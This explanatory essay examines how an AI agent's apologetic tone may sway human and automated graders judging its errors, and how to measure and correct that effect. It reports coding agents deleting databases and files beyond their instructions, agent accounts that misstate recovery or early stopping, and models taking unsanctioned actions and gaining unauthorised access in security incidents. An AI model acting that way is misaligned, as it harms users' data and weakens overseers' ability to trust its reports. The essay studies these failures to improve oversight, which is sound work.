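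A grader that has learned to treat apologies as a sign of safety may keep doing so even when told not to. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, new definitions of safety. Under one definition, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual set of user requests, the new definitions should have changed more than 15 percent of verdicts, but the models changed only about 5 percent.

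The models were more than twice as responsive when the researchers kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2. The models could evidently apply much more of the new rules than they did with the original labels, but the word "safe" seems to have brought back the meaning they learned in training. Alloula and colleagues didn't test apologies, so we can only guess that a learned preference for apologies would be equally hard to override.

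### Models grading their own actions

The position of an action in a conversation can also affect how severely a model rates it. Developers sometimes ask an agent to check its own work, much as the employee in the database example might ask the agent how serious the deletion was. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had 10 models rate the same action in different places. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own earlier message or in the same message as the rating.

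Models tended to rate the same action as less risky or more correct when it was presented as their own. In one code review test, this bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a project. In a simulation where an agent could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action.

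The bias was larger for bad work than for good work. In the baseline, a model given one working and one failing piece of code would rate the working one higher about 99 percent of the time. This fell to 89 percent when the model wrote and rated the code in the same message. More reasoning before the rating did not consistently help.

Telling a model "you wrote this" barely changed its ratings. The effect came mainly from the structure of the conversation and was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. A developer who tests a grader only on other models' work could therefore miss the problem.

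Self-attribution can distort an experiment on tone, although it is not a tone effect, because the wording of the action stays the same. If an agent rates its own contrite report in the original conversation while a separate model rates the flat report in a new one, a lower severity score for the contrite report could come entirely from self-attribution.

### How people and models rank errors

Models don't weigh errors exactly as people do, even when tone and authorship are the same. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and three other models score the Chinese image descriptions that had one wrong detail. The table shows the average quality score for each kind of error minus the average for a wrong age, when graders saw a correct description but no image. A negative number means graders judged the error worse than a wrong age.

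| | Wrong gender | Wrong clothing colour | Wrong clothing type |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −25 | −12 | +8 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | +1 | +9 |
| Doubao | −22 | −4 | +3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −16 | +1 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −13 | +4 | +11 |

The people and the models all judged a wrong gender to be the worst error and a wrong type of clothing the mildest, but only the people judged a wrong colour to be clearly worse than a wrong age. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did no better at this distinction than DeepSeek-V3.

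Sun and colleagues suggest that models learned the seriousness of gender errors from social norms in text but lack the visual experience that makes a wrong colour striking. People did rate colour errors more harshly when they could see the image. The models reproduced only part of the human ranking, and their scores alone would not have shown which part.

### What a grader can reveal about human bias

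An automated grader's bias may not match people's, even though models learn from human writing and human choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined stylistic features that can mislead preference models, which are trained to predict people's choices. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, so the models had learned to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

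People and automated graders may also react differently to apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's annotators judged only the original answers, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to the altered ones. A person who reads "I cannot respond to this" followed by ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory might find the answer absurd and mark it down. Conversely, a sincere apology for deleting records might make people judge the error less harshly, while an automated grader might ignore the apology because it doesn't resemble a refusal.

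An automated grader can still help researchers study people. It can score thousands of matched pairs cheaply and identify the wordings most worth testing on human raters. It can also reveal a link between apologies and preferred answers in a preference dataset, as Ravuru and Srivastava's program did, though the link may exist only because the safe answers happened to be refusals.

When an automated grader makes the decision itself, its bias matters whether or not people share it. A developer who uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare the safety of two chatbots could favour the more apologetic one even if no human reader would.

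## Professional graders: judges, red-teamers and incident reviewers

A developer who trusts neither automated graders nor hurried crowdworkers could hire professionals, on the theory that people who regularly hear apologies learn to look past them. Trial judges offer the best test of this theory because they have legal training and long experience evaluating apologies from defendants who hope for a lighter penalty.

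In *Contrition in the Courtroom*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2013) ran six experiments with 996 judges, whom they recruited at training conferences without mentioning apologies. Each judge read one version of a written case, with or without an apology. Fault was already clear, so the apology revealed little about who had done wrong. Some of the apologies also contained an explanation or a promise, so those versions differed in more than the apology itself.

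### Six experiments on trial judges

| Case | What the judges decided | No apology | Apology | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handsaw injury | Fair settlement (median) | $212,500 | $300,000 | No |
| Fall at a barbecue | Fair settlement (median) | $100,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Holiday debt | Unwillingness to cancel it (1–6) | 4.50 | 4.46 | No |
| Speeding | Fine (average) | $173 | $246 | Yes |
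| Threat against a judge | Prison sentence (average) | 1.92 years | 1.53 years | Yes |
| Street robbery | Prison sentence (average) | 33.4 months | 31.7 months | Yes |

In the handsaw case, a man had lost two fingers to a saw with a defective guard. The manufacturer conceded liability, so the 125 federal judges only had to put a value on his pain and suffering. In one version, the company's chief executive told the man he was terribly sorry and accepted full responsibility. If anything, judges who read this version suggested a higher settlement, though the difference could be chance (p = .13). Lawyers who tried to predict the judges' figures tended to guess lower when the case included the apology.

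Rachlinski and colleagues tested whether an apology would matter more when liability depended on fault. They gave 101 Florida judges a case in which a drunken guest had knocked a chair out from under his host, either clumsily or as a prank. The apology had no reliable effect in either version.

These two experiments are the most relevant to error severity. Since nobody disputed liability, the settlement figure was close to a pure estimate of harm, and the apology did not detectably lower it. But the judges disagreed so much that a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. In the handsaw case, a quarter of them suggested $100,000 or less and another quarter suggested $500,000 or more.

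The third case went to 113 bankruptcy judges. A man with a long history of debt had put a holiday in Cancún on a new credit card, lost his job for going, and asked the court to cancel the debt of almost $3,000. Telling the judge that he was truly sorry for his reckless spending did not significantly change the judges' decisions. The experiment had about a 74 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller one. In a separate experiment by Robbennolt and Lawless, 41 percent of bankruptcy judges approved a couple's repayment plan when the couple apologised and 34 percent when they did not, but this difference was not significant either.

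The 103 administrative law judges read about a traffic case in which a woman had driven at 52 miles per hour through a 35 zone with confusing signs. She told the court that she was tired, rarely drove and hadn't seen the signs. When she added that she was very sorry, was entirely to blame and wouldn't do it again, the average fine rose by 42 percent. Rachlinski and colleagues suspect that the judges found her insincere. Taking all the blame may also have sounded like a sudden change of story after her earlier explanation.

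The researchers also varied how attractive the driver looked in her photograph. The more attractive driver received a higher average fine, the opposite of what a halo effect would produce, but the difference was not significant.

Apologies helped only in the two criminal cases. In the first, a man had threatened to kill a judge. Rachlinski and colleagues tried to maximize the apology's effect by telling their 310 participants that this judge was a colleague and friend. The apology took about five months off a sentence of nearly two years. The exception was a group of 34 federal judges working under sentencing guidelines, who gave slightly but not significantly longer sentences after the apology.

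In the robbery case, the apology shortened the average sentence by about 5 percent. Minnesota's guidelines recommended 33 months, and nearly two-thirds of the 244 judges imposed exactly that whether or not the robber apologised. The apology had a clearer effect on the rest, raising the share of judges who went below the recommendation from 12 to 23 percent and lowering the share who went above it from 23 to 14 percent. For comparison, Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study in which laypeople cut hypothetical sentences by 30 to 61 percent for offenders who apologised, depending on what else they did to show remorse.

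### Why judges resist apologies

Rachlinski and colleagues offer several explanations. A judge is not the person the defendant harmed, so may feel no anger for an apology to soothe. This fits the results reasonably well, because apologies helped in criminal cases, where a judge is supposed to express the community's outrage. Judges may also treat an apology as an admission, or as a sign that the harm was worse than they had thought. They may have too little in common with most defendants to sympathise with them, or may rightly doubt people who stand to gain from seeming sorry. Or they may be jaded, as the writer G. K. Chesterton thought when he complained that legal officials "have got used to it".

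Rachlinski and colleagues found that years on the bench did not significantly change the apology's effect in the traffic and criminal experiments. If judges resisted apologies because they had heard so many, the longest-serving judges should have resisted them most. Newly appointed judges shortened the sentence for the threat by about a fifth, no more than the Ohio and Canadian judges did. A few months in court may be enough to make anyone cynical, but legal training, the judge's role, or the kind of person who becomes a judge could explain the resistance equally well.

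Hearing apologies often doesn't seem to make every official resistant to them. In a Canadian survey that Rachlinski and colleagues cite, drivers who apologised to the police officer who stopped them tended to get smaller fines, although traffic officers presumably hear apologies constantly. Apologetic drivers may have differed in other ways, such as how fast they were going. Traffic officers also differ from judges in that they receive the apology themselves, whereas a judge usually watches someone apologise to somebody else.

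A grader who resists an apology can also still be biased by it. In traffic court, the apology raised the penalty, and the change was proportionally larger than in either criminal case. A reviewer who has read "I deeply regret this" many times might similarly mark the contrite report of the 200 deleted records more harshly than the flat one. A developer who hired experienced graders to avoid leniency might then get the opposite bias and not notice, because harsh grading can be mistaken for rigour.

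### Attitudes, pace and the missing victim

Judges work differently from most people who grade AI. A sentencing judge has a case file and a hearing, while the crowdworkers in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) spent an average of less than a minute on most items.

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 participants to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and planted errors in some of the figures. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had completed a survey of their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a favourable view missed more of the errors, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall.

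Beck and colleagues found that people differ in how many errors they catch even when every answer is objectively right or wrong, and that their attitude to AI predicts some of the difference. This is not evidence that tone has an effect, because the researchers measured attitudes without trying to change them and always presented the AI's suggestion in the same neutral sentence. A friendly message might temporarily make a neutral grader behave like someone enthusiastic about AI, but nobody has tested that here.

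The experiment also tested measures that a manager of graders might try. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. Starting with three wrong figures in a row did not make people noticeably more alert. When they had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer. This could matter in any organisation where a high severity rating means a longer form. The extra work and the agent's apology would both give a tired reviewer a reason to choose the lower rating.

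Expertise should help most with errors that people can notice only if they understand the rules. Participants caught 82 percent of mistyped figures but only 31 percent of figures that violated the definitions in their instructions. A database administrator would likewise notice consequences of a deletion that a general rater would miss, and would need to rely less on the agent's account of the damage.

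Other irrelevant information can still sway experts. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* describes a 2026 experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos with 1,339 practising teachers in Greece. Teachers who saw work that deserved 8 out of 10 with a recommended mark of 5 stayed closer to the 5 if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. When the work deserved only 2, the supposed source made no measurable difference. An incident reviewer who starts from an automated severity score might therefore be slow to correct one that is too harsh.

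Warnings may not solve the problem either. The same page mentions a trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not significantly reduce students' over-reliance on it, but made them ignore correct recommendations more often.

Like judges, people who grade AI outputs are usually not the ones harmed by the error, but a court can hear from the victim. In the robbery experiment, some judges also read a statement by the victim, who described severe headaches, memory problems and the loss of her job. The average sentence was 30.8 months without the statement and about 33.3 months with it. Judges who read the robber's apology but nothing from the victim gave the shortest sentences, averaging 29.5 months.

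Someone grading an agent's work is usually in the same position as that last group. The transcript includes the agent's apology but nothing from the customers whose records have disappeared. The victim's statement contained real information about harm, so judges had good reason to consider it. A grader who never receives such information may underestimate the harm even if the apology has no effect.

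### From transcript to summary

Suppose a red-teamer asks the database agent to clean up a test database using ambiguous instructions, to see what it will do. It deletes 200 records that it should have kept and then writes the contrite report. By the time the finding reaches an overseer, meaning whoever decides what to do about the agent, it may have gone through several versions:

| Document | Invented wording | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
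|---|---|---|
| Transcript | A log of 200 deletions, then "I am so sorry" | The agent had not foreseen the loss |
| Agent's own account | "I stopped as soon as I realised my mistake" | It stopped early and limited the damage |
| Red-teamer's report | "The agent recognised the error and apologised" | It found the error without help |
| Summary for the overseer | "The agent made an error but self-corrected" | It restored the records |

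The last version no longer contains an apology, but it does contain the false claim that the error was corrected. An overseer who carefully disregards apologies would still underestimate the harm, because an earlier reader has already turned the apology into a statement about recovery. The overseer would need the log to catch this.

Incident reviewers can be even further removed from the logs. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, this review would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work.

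Human reviewers at this scale depend on a model to select transcripts for them. Anthropic does not report any effect of tone on Claude's selections. But if a reviewing model accepted another model's reassuring explanation, no person would see the transcript or rate the error's severity.

Some evidence has no tone. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes how its security team found a serious incident in July 2026. Staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems during a test, without needing an explanation or apology from the agents.

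### Coding agents that apologised

Journalists also review incidents, and they have come to emphasize the apology. Early coverage of the Replit case quoted the agent's dramatic admission, but Landymore's headline featured its false claim that the database was impossible to restore. Some later headlines gave the contrition more prominence.

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The headline of *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) ended by saying that the agent had apologised. The article's description wrongly named Anthropic as Cursor's operator, so a reader could learn from it that the agent had apologised but not which company ran the tool. According to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), PocketOS founder Jer Crane blamed Cursor and Claude for the loss of three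 months of customer data, while online readers blamed Crane.

That July, the Russian site SecurityLab used an agent's confession as a headline, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame" (translated from Russian). The agent, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

A case from September 2026 shows how loosely people use the word "apology". Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files and then apologised. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, a developer had told the agent to work on a copy of his files and leave the originals alone. But 614 folders in the copy were pointers to the originals, and the agent followed them while cleaning up. In less than two minutes it deleted 48,218 working files and the stored history that would have let him restore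 them. It then addressed him by name and told him to stop and read its message.

"I broke something" discloses an error and "I am to blame" accepts blame, but neither expresses regret. Headlines that call such messages apologies make the agents sound more emotional than the quoted words do.

Reddit users found the September message funny and harshly criticised the developer for neglecting basic precautions. They had reason to blame someone who let an agent near irreplaceable files, whatever the agent said afterwards. The agent's frank or apologetic tone may also have shifted blame onto its owner, but nobody has shown readers the same story without the message, so these cases can't separate the two explanations.

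Replit's new safeguards would have been just as useful if the agent had been rude instead of regretful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded to its own incident in a similar way. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it improved its security, monitoring and the isolation of its test environments.

### Contrition as evidence about the next task

A person who is genuinely sorry remembers what happened and has a reason to behave differently. A language model's parameters normally stay the same after a conversation, so unless someone retrains it or gives it a record of the incident, the intention stated in "I won't do it again" has no effect on later conversations. The apology is also weak evidence of reliability because, as with Uber's emails, reliable and unreliable agents can both apologise easily.

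A model's correct moral judgments can be a poor guide to its conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the incident at the AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people. They found that the model often called an attack harmful when asked about it, yet carried it out when they replayed the scenario. Several other models showed similar inconsistencies. The researchers suggest that the model's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't test this explanation.

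The finding concerns judgments of harm, not apologies, and the institute was testing the models under unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off and that it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. But writing an apology is much more like answering a direct question than carrying out a long task. A thoughtful apology may show that a model can recognise an error afterwards, but avoiding the error while working is a different ability.

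Developers can get better evidence than any apology provides. They can restore a test database and give the agent the same job again, whereas a judge can't put a defendant back on the same street to see whether he commits another robbery. If the agent deletes nothing improperly in 50 independent attempts, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of improper deletions is below 6 percent on that job, though not on different ones.

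### Crediting the report without excusing the error

A good objection to giving contrition so little weight is that training may produce agents that keep quiet if graders punish those that confess. Honest self-reports are valuable, particularly when nobody else has noticed what the agent did.

Suppose a developer deducts 3 points for an error the agent admits and 5 points for one it hides, but finds only 30 percent of the hidden ones. An agent that hides an error then loses 1.5 points on average, half of what it would lose by admitting it. For admitting errors to be the better choice, the developer would have to find more than 60 percent of hidden errors, deduct more than 10 points for each one found, or deduct less than 1.5 points for an admitted one.

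This is a strong argument for rewarding disclosure, but not for rewarding regret. Guidance written for human offenders helps to separate the two. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies and Remorse in Criminal Contexts*, Smith (2017) argues that officials too often judge remorse by gut feeling, which favours offenders who resemble them or who can afford coaching. The guidelines instead ask officials to check whether the offender gives a detailed account that matches the record, accepts blame or only expresses sympathy, and identifies each harm separately. Smith thinks offenders gain credibility by volunteering incriminating evidence, especially if prosecutors didn't know about it. Someone who claims to have disclosed everything and later admits to more should lose credibility.

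The contrite report of the 200 deleted records falls short of these standards on detail as well as blame. It gives the number of records but not which customers they belonged to or how the filter went wrong.

Smith's criteria need some adjustment for language models. An offender who can explain the moral principle behind a law may have learned something, but a chatbot can produce such an explanation about almost anything. Smith also values written statements because reviewers can study them closely, but fluent writing is what language models do most easily. The most useful criteria are therefore those a grader can check against a log: what the agent deleted, when it reported the deletion, and whether its report left anything out.

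A developer can use these criteria to score the report separately from the error. The agent in the September case would get a high mark for telling the developer to stop and read its message. The severity score for its error would be the same as if it had said nothing, unless the warning saved some of his files.

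## Measuring the tone effect and reducing it

There is almost no direct evidence on whether an AI agent's apologies make its graders more lenient. No published experiment seems to have varied only how warm or apologetic the language around an AI error was, then asked raters or red-teamers how severe the error was.

### The closest existing experiments

*AI Apology* (2024) reviews 85 papers from 2020 to 2023 on machines that apologise, most of which report studies with human participants. These studies measured trust most often. The review lists eight studies under "Tolerance/ severity of failure", a heading that combines two outcomes. At least one, Lv and colleagues' work on cute assistants, measured tolerance. Another may have measured severity, so a direct test could exist.

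Some of the reviewed experiments changed little more than one word, comparing messages such as "Sorry, an error occurred" and "An error occurred". According to the review, Pompe and colleagues (2022) found that people behaved more trustingly after the apologetic wording. Asking participants to rate the error's severity would have shown whether the apology also made it seem less severe.

In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood et al., 2022), 37 people ordered shopping from five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant confused two things with the same name, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and found the right item once the user complained. One assistant didn't apologise. The other four apologised seriously or casually, and either accepted the blame or shifted it to their engineers.

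People liked the assistant that apologised seriously and accepted the blame more than the one that didn't apologise (4.26 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). But they were less willing to use the one that apologised seriously and blamed its engineers (3.24 against 3.81 for no apology). The apologies gave different explanations for the error, so the responses weren't matched pairs, and participants didn't rate how bad the error was.

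More recent work has the same gap. Wang, Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Effects of Chatbot Recovery Strategies and Anthropomorphic Image Type*, compared emotional and informational responses to a chatbot's failure, but measured satisfaction. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* describes an experiment that measured trust and forgiveness after 464 people read corporate apologies with a warm or competent tone.

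### Choosing the errors and writing the pairs

A direct test should start with a few errors whose order of severity is already clear, which would show whether raters understand the scale. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) has good examples. In one of its experiments, people gave an AI system an average rating of 95 when it detected everyone near a railway line, 79 when it raised a false alarm and 65 when it missed someone. The average fell to 38 when the system missed people on the tracks right in front of the train.

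Researchers can also plant errors in answers, so that they know where the errors are. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), GPT-4 wrote answers with one minor factual error, several minor ones, or several major ones.

*Role of empathy in the perception of medical errors in patient encounters* (Hannan, Sanchez and colleagues, 2019) shows why a test of tone has to keep the error the same. The study surveyed 181 people about their last medical appointment. Those who rated their provider as highly empathetic had 80 percent lower odds of reporting a medical error than those who gave low ratings. The estimate is imprecise because only 15 people reported an error, and its confidence interval runs from 40 to 96 percent lower.

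Patients may have overlooked kind providers' errors, kind providers may have made fewer errors, or patients who noticed an error may have remembered the provider as less kind. Matched pairs rule out the last two explanations because both versions contain the same error and the researchers decide who sees which version.

For a few dozen errors, a person can write the versions by hand. Warm or contrite sentences make a message longer, so the neutral version needs a similar amount of neutral text. The flat report of the 200 deleted records could include, "This message concerns the cleanup of the customer database. The job has now ended." The versions also need similar emphasis. *AI Apology* notes that Zhang and colleagues (2023) meant to vary how much responsibility a machine accepted, but used words such as "very", "totally" and "probably" unevenly across the versions.

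A language model can write larger sets. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), researchers instructed a model to write two answers that differed only in one marked passage, then checked that the rest of the text didn't give the answer away. A test of tone would instead mark the sentence containing the error, keep it word for word, and change the tone of everything else.

Models often change more than they should when they rewrite a text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever else it was supposed to change. If raters then prefer the warm version, they may be responding to its spelling. The researchers' solution is to rewrite the text twice and ignore the original:

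*tone effect = R(warm rewrite) − R(neutral rewrite of the warm rewrite)*

Suppose raters give a carelessly typed, flat report a severity of 3.6, its warm rewrite 3.1, and a neutral rewrite of the warm version 3.4. Comparing the warm rewrite with the original would give a tone effect of −0.5, but 0.2 of that drop comes from the tidier writing. The two rewrites are equally tidy, so comparing them isolates the effect of tone, which is −0.3.

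Reber and colleagues designed the method for reward models, but it could also work for human raters. The method assumes that the rewriting model makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and that these changes add the same amount to the score whatever the tone. It can't fix a rewrite that changes the facts. When GPT-4o made film reviews more positive, it changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie". A warm rewrite that changed "deleted" to "tidied up" would spoil a matched pair in the same way.

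People who won't be rating the errors should therefore check every pair. They could use the questions from *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), in which an automated grader compared 480 statistical analyses with the correct interpretation of the data. The grader recorded separately whether the factual conclusion had changed or only the tone, and flagged analyses that made a result sound better than the data justified. For the database agent, the checkers would use the log as the correct account, and the researchers would fix or drop any pair whose facts differ.

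The checkers should also confirm that the tones differ. Yazan and colleagues asked people how much they agreed that a chatbot's answers were warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic, and the four ratings were highly consistent with one another. Contrition needs a separate question, such as whether the message expresses regret.

### Assigning versions and asking questions

A rater who sees the warm and neutral versions of an error in a row will probably guess the purpose of the experiment and give them the same score. To avoid this, one group can rate half the errors in warm versions and the other half in neutral ones, while a second group does the opposite. A week or more later, each group rates the versions it hasn't seen. Each session then has equal numbers of warm and neutral versions, so a rater who becomes stricter over time won't create a false tone effect.

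Practice reduces careless mistakes. Sun and colleagues had participants rate eight practice descriptions before the 64 that counted. They also recorded reaction times, which in a test of tone could show whether people read friendly reports more quickly. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends short tasks and a small pilot to find unclear instructions. In their survey, Kraus and Kroll asked 86 people ten questions each plus a control question, and excluded the six who failed it.

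Automated graders need a new conversation for each item, because the pattern of their earlier verdicts can influence later ones. *AMEL* (2026) documents this effect in yes-or-no judgments about code, content moderation and nutrition. A study also needs more than one automated grader, however many pairs each one scores. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) shows that different models grading the same medical answers can support opposite conclusions, each statistically significant.

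Raters should first mark any error they find. The experimenter then points out the error to everyone and asks how much harm it did and how much the agent is to blame. If only those who noticed the error rated the harm, the warm and neutral groups might no longer be comparable. For example, if warmth hid the error from hurried raters but not from careful ones, the remaining raters of the warm version would be unusually careful and might also be unusually strict.

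Questions about harm and blame should appear on separate screens, because answering one question can affect the answer to another. In *Style Over Substance*, GPT-4 ranked answers with several minor factual errors as more helpful than answers written in an advanced learner's English. When a single prompt asked about helpfulness, accuracy and language together, GPT-4 reversed that helpfulness ranking.

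### How many pairs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting:

*n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × s² / d²*

Here *d* is the smallest shift of interest, and *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences, which measures how much the gap between the warm and neutral scores varies from pair to pair. The *z* values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a 5 percent significance level and 0.84 for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift if it exists. For a shift of 0.25 on a five-point scale and a standard deviation of 1.0,

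*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.0² / 0.25² ≈ 126 pairs*

Smaller effects require many more pairs. The apologies in Szanton and colleagues' studies lowered perceived harm by an average of about 0.09 points, and detecting a shift that small would take about 970 pairs. The number of pairs depends just as much on the standard deviation, and only a pilot can provide a realistic value for it. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the original calculation would give 283 pairs.

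With 126 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 0.17 points on either side of the estimate, so a result near zero wouldn't prove that tone has no effect.

The formula also assumes that the paired differences are independent. This would be reasonable if 126 people each judged a different error, but most studies reuse both raters and errors. Some people find apologies touching and others find them irritating, so 20 differences from one person partly repeat the same information. Reusing errors causes a similar problem, because an apology may affect judgments of some errors more than others.

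If *R* raters each judge both versions of *I* errors, the variance of the average difference is

*a/R + b/I + c/(R × I)*

where *a* is how much the tone effect varies between raters, *b* is how much it varies between errors, and *c* is the remaining variation. To keep 80 percent power for a shift of 0.25, this variance has to be no more than (0.25/2.8)², or about 0.008. Suppose that *a* and *b* are each 0.05 and *c* is 0.90, which add up to the same total variance as before. With 20 errors, the study would need 18 raters and 360 pairs instead of 126. With six errors, *b/I* alone exceeds 0.008, so no number of raters would be enough. A developer who wants to know about errors in general should therefore collect a wide range of them before hiring more raters.

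### Neutral rewriting and blind grading

The most direct remedy is to have a language model restate each output in a neutral tone before anyone grades it. The best evidence comes from studies of automated graders that favour their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of two competing models in the same style. This lowered one measure of self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 8.4 to 5.9 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. The shared styles were "attractive" for Llama and "humorous" for Qwen, so giving every output the same tone may matter more than making the tone neutral.

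Rewriting can only correct misjudgments that style caused. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions to maths problems that an automated grader had scored at least two points too high or too low, and rewrote them in a standard format. The grader still got 89 percent of them wrong by a similar margin. It apparently had trouble following the students' reasoning, even when the writing was tidier.

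*Judging the Judges* (2026) recommends either standardising the format of answers or telling automated graders to ignore it. People in that study preferred the more elaborately formatted answer 57 percent of the time, while four of the five automated graders preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Instructions take less work than rewriting answers, but their wording matters. The prompt in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) told graders not to penalise informal language or poor spelling. An instruction about apologies would also have to tell graders not to give credit for them.

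Schools use blind grading for a similar reason, because a teacher who doesn't know whose work it is can't favour the student. Hiding the source of a suggested mark would have stopped an AI label from swaying the Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026).

Tone is harder to hide than a label because it runs through the whole text. Rewriting each output to hide its tone requires an extra model call, and somebody still has to check that the new version contains the same facts.

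### Rating harm before reading the apology

An agent's actions are often logged separately from its own account of them, so a grader can read the log and record a harm score before reading the agent's message. The grader can then change the score only by citing a fact in the message that justifies the change. For example, the grader could cite "the records are in the recycle bin" but not "the agent seems sorry."

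No experiment seems to have tested this procedure on AI errors. It relies on people's reluctance to move far from a number already in front of them, which the Greek teachers showed when they stayed close to an unfairly low recommended mark. The same reluctance could make a grader slow to lower the score after learning good news about recovery. Keeping both scores lets a reviewer see how often graders changed their minds and the reasons they gave.

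The procedure requires little more than a second screen. It works poorly for false statements in a chatbot's answer, because the friendly text and the error are the same text. In that case, someone else could copy out the false claim for the grader to rate on its own.

### Anchored scales

An anchored scale gives a description of each severity level, such as "irreversible action affecting only the current user", so graders can match the error to a description instead of relying on a general impression. The scale takes little effort to use once someone has written it, but the descriptions can introduce new problems.

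*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) includes a seven-point toxicity scale with a description for every level. Level 2 includes a "mildly negative or dismissive tone". This is reasonable for toxicity because tone is part of it, but a severity scale with such a level would build in the bias it was supposed to prevent. The top of the scale is also confusing, because level 7 covers both hate speech and any language that many people would probably consider offensive, which could describe much of what belongs at levels 4 to 6.

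Overly strict definitions can also make graders agree on the wrong answer. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who classified violence on American television. The researchers' detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, presumably because someone falling off a trampoline counted as an injury.

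Kraus and Kroll distinguish content that anyone can observe, such as how often a word appears, from content that people have to interpret using their own experience. Anyone can observe how many records were deleted and whether a backup exists, but deciding how much the loss matters to the company takes judgment. A good scale would define most of its levels by observable facts and leave the rest to someone who knows the business. Agreement among graders is a useful check on the observable part but a poor test of whether the scale measures real severity.

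### Checking facts with tools

A grader can search the web, run code or query a database to check what an agent reports. This should reduce the influence of tone, because the grader can rely on the results of those checks. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that such tools often made automated graders more accurate. The tools helped most with advanced coding answers, also helped with long factual ones, and had mixed results in advanced maths.

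In the database example, a query could show whether the 200 records are still in the recycle bin but not how much their loss would matter, so tone could still affect that part of the score. The tools also add cost and complexity, and they only help when graders use them, as Liao and Sundar's experiment with optional verification buttons showed.

### Adjusting scores for tone

When changing the grading process is impractical, a developer can adjust the scores afterwards. If matched pairs show that contrition lowers severity ratings by 0.3 points on average, the developer adds 0.3 to the ratings of contrite reports. This adds almost no work per score and can be applied to old data. Arena's style control uses the same idea but estimates the effect from ordinary votes.

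A correction estimated from ordinary data can be wrong. Suppose a hospital used Hannan and colleagues' survey to adjust its error reports for empathy. If kind providers really do make fewer errors, the adjustment would remove a true difference and make them look worse than they are. Estimating the effect from matched pairs avoids this problem.

Adjusting scores by the average tone effect can give the wrong result for a single report, even when the average is correct. If apologetic language makes half the graders lower their severity scores by 1 point and the other half raise theirs by 0.4, the average effect is −0.3, but adding 0.3 to every score leaves each one off by 0.7. Adjustment is therefore more suitable for comparing two models over hundreds of reports than for deciding what to do about a single incident.

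*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to build the correction into training. A language model rewrites answers to make one real quality, such as accuracy, worse while changing as little else as possible. Training a reward model on pairs of original and rewritten answers should teach it to respond to that quality and ignore irrelevant features. The researchers acknowledge that the rewrites are imperfect, so the reward model could also learn from unintended changes.

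### Mixed panels

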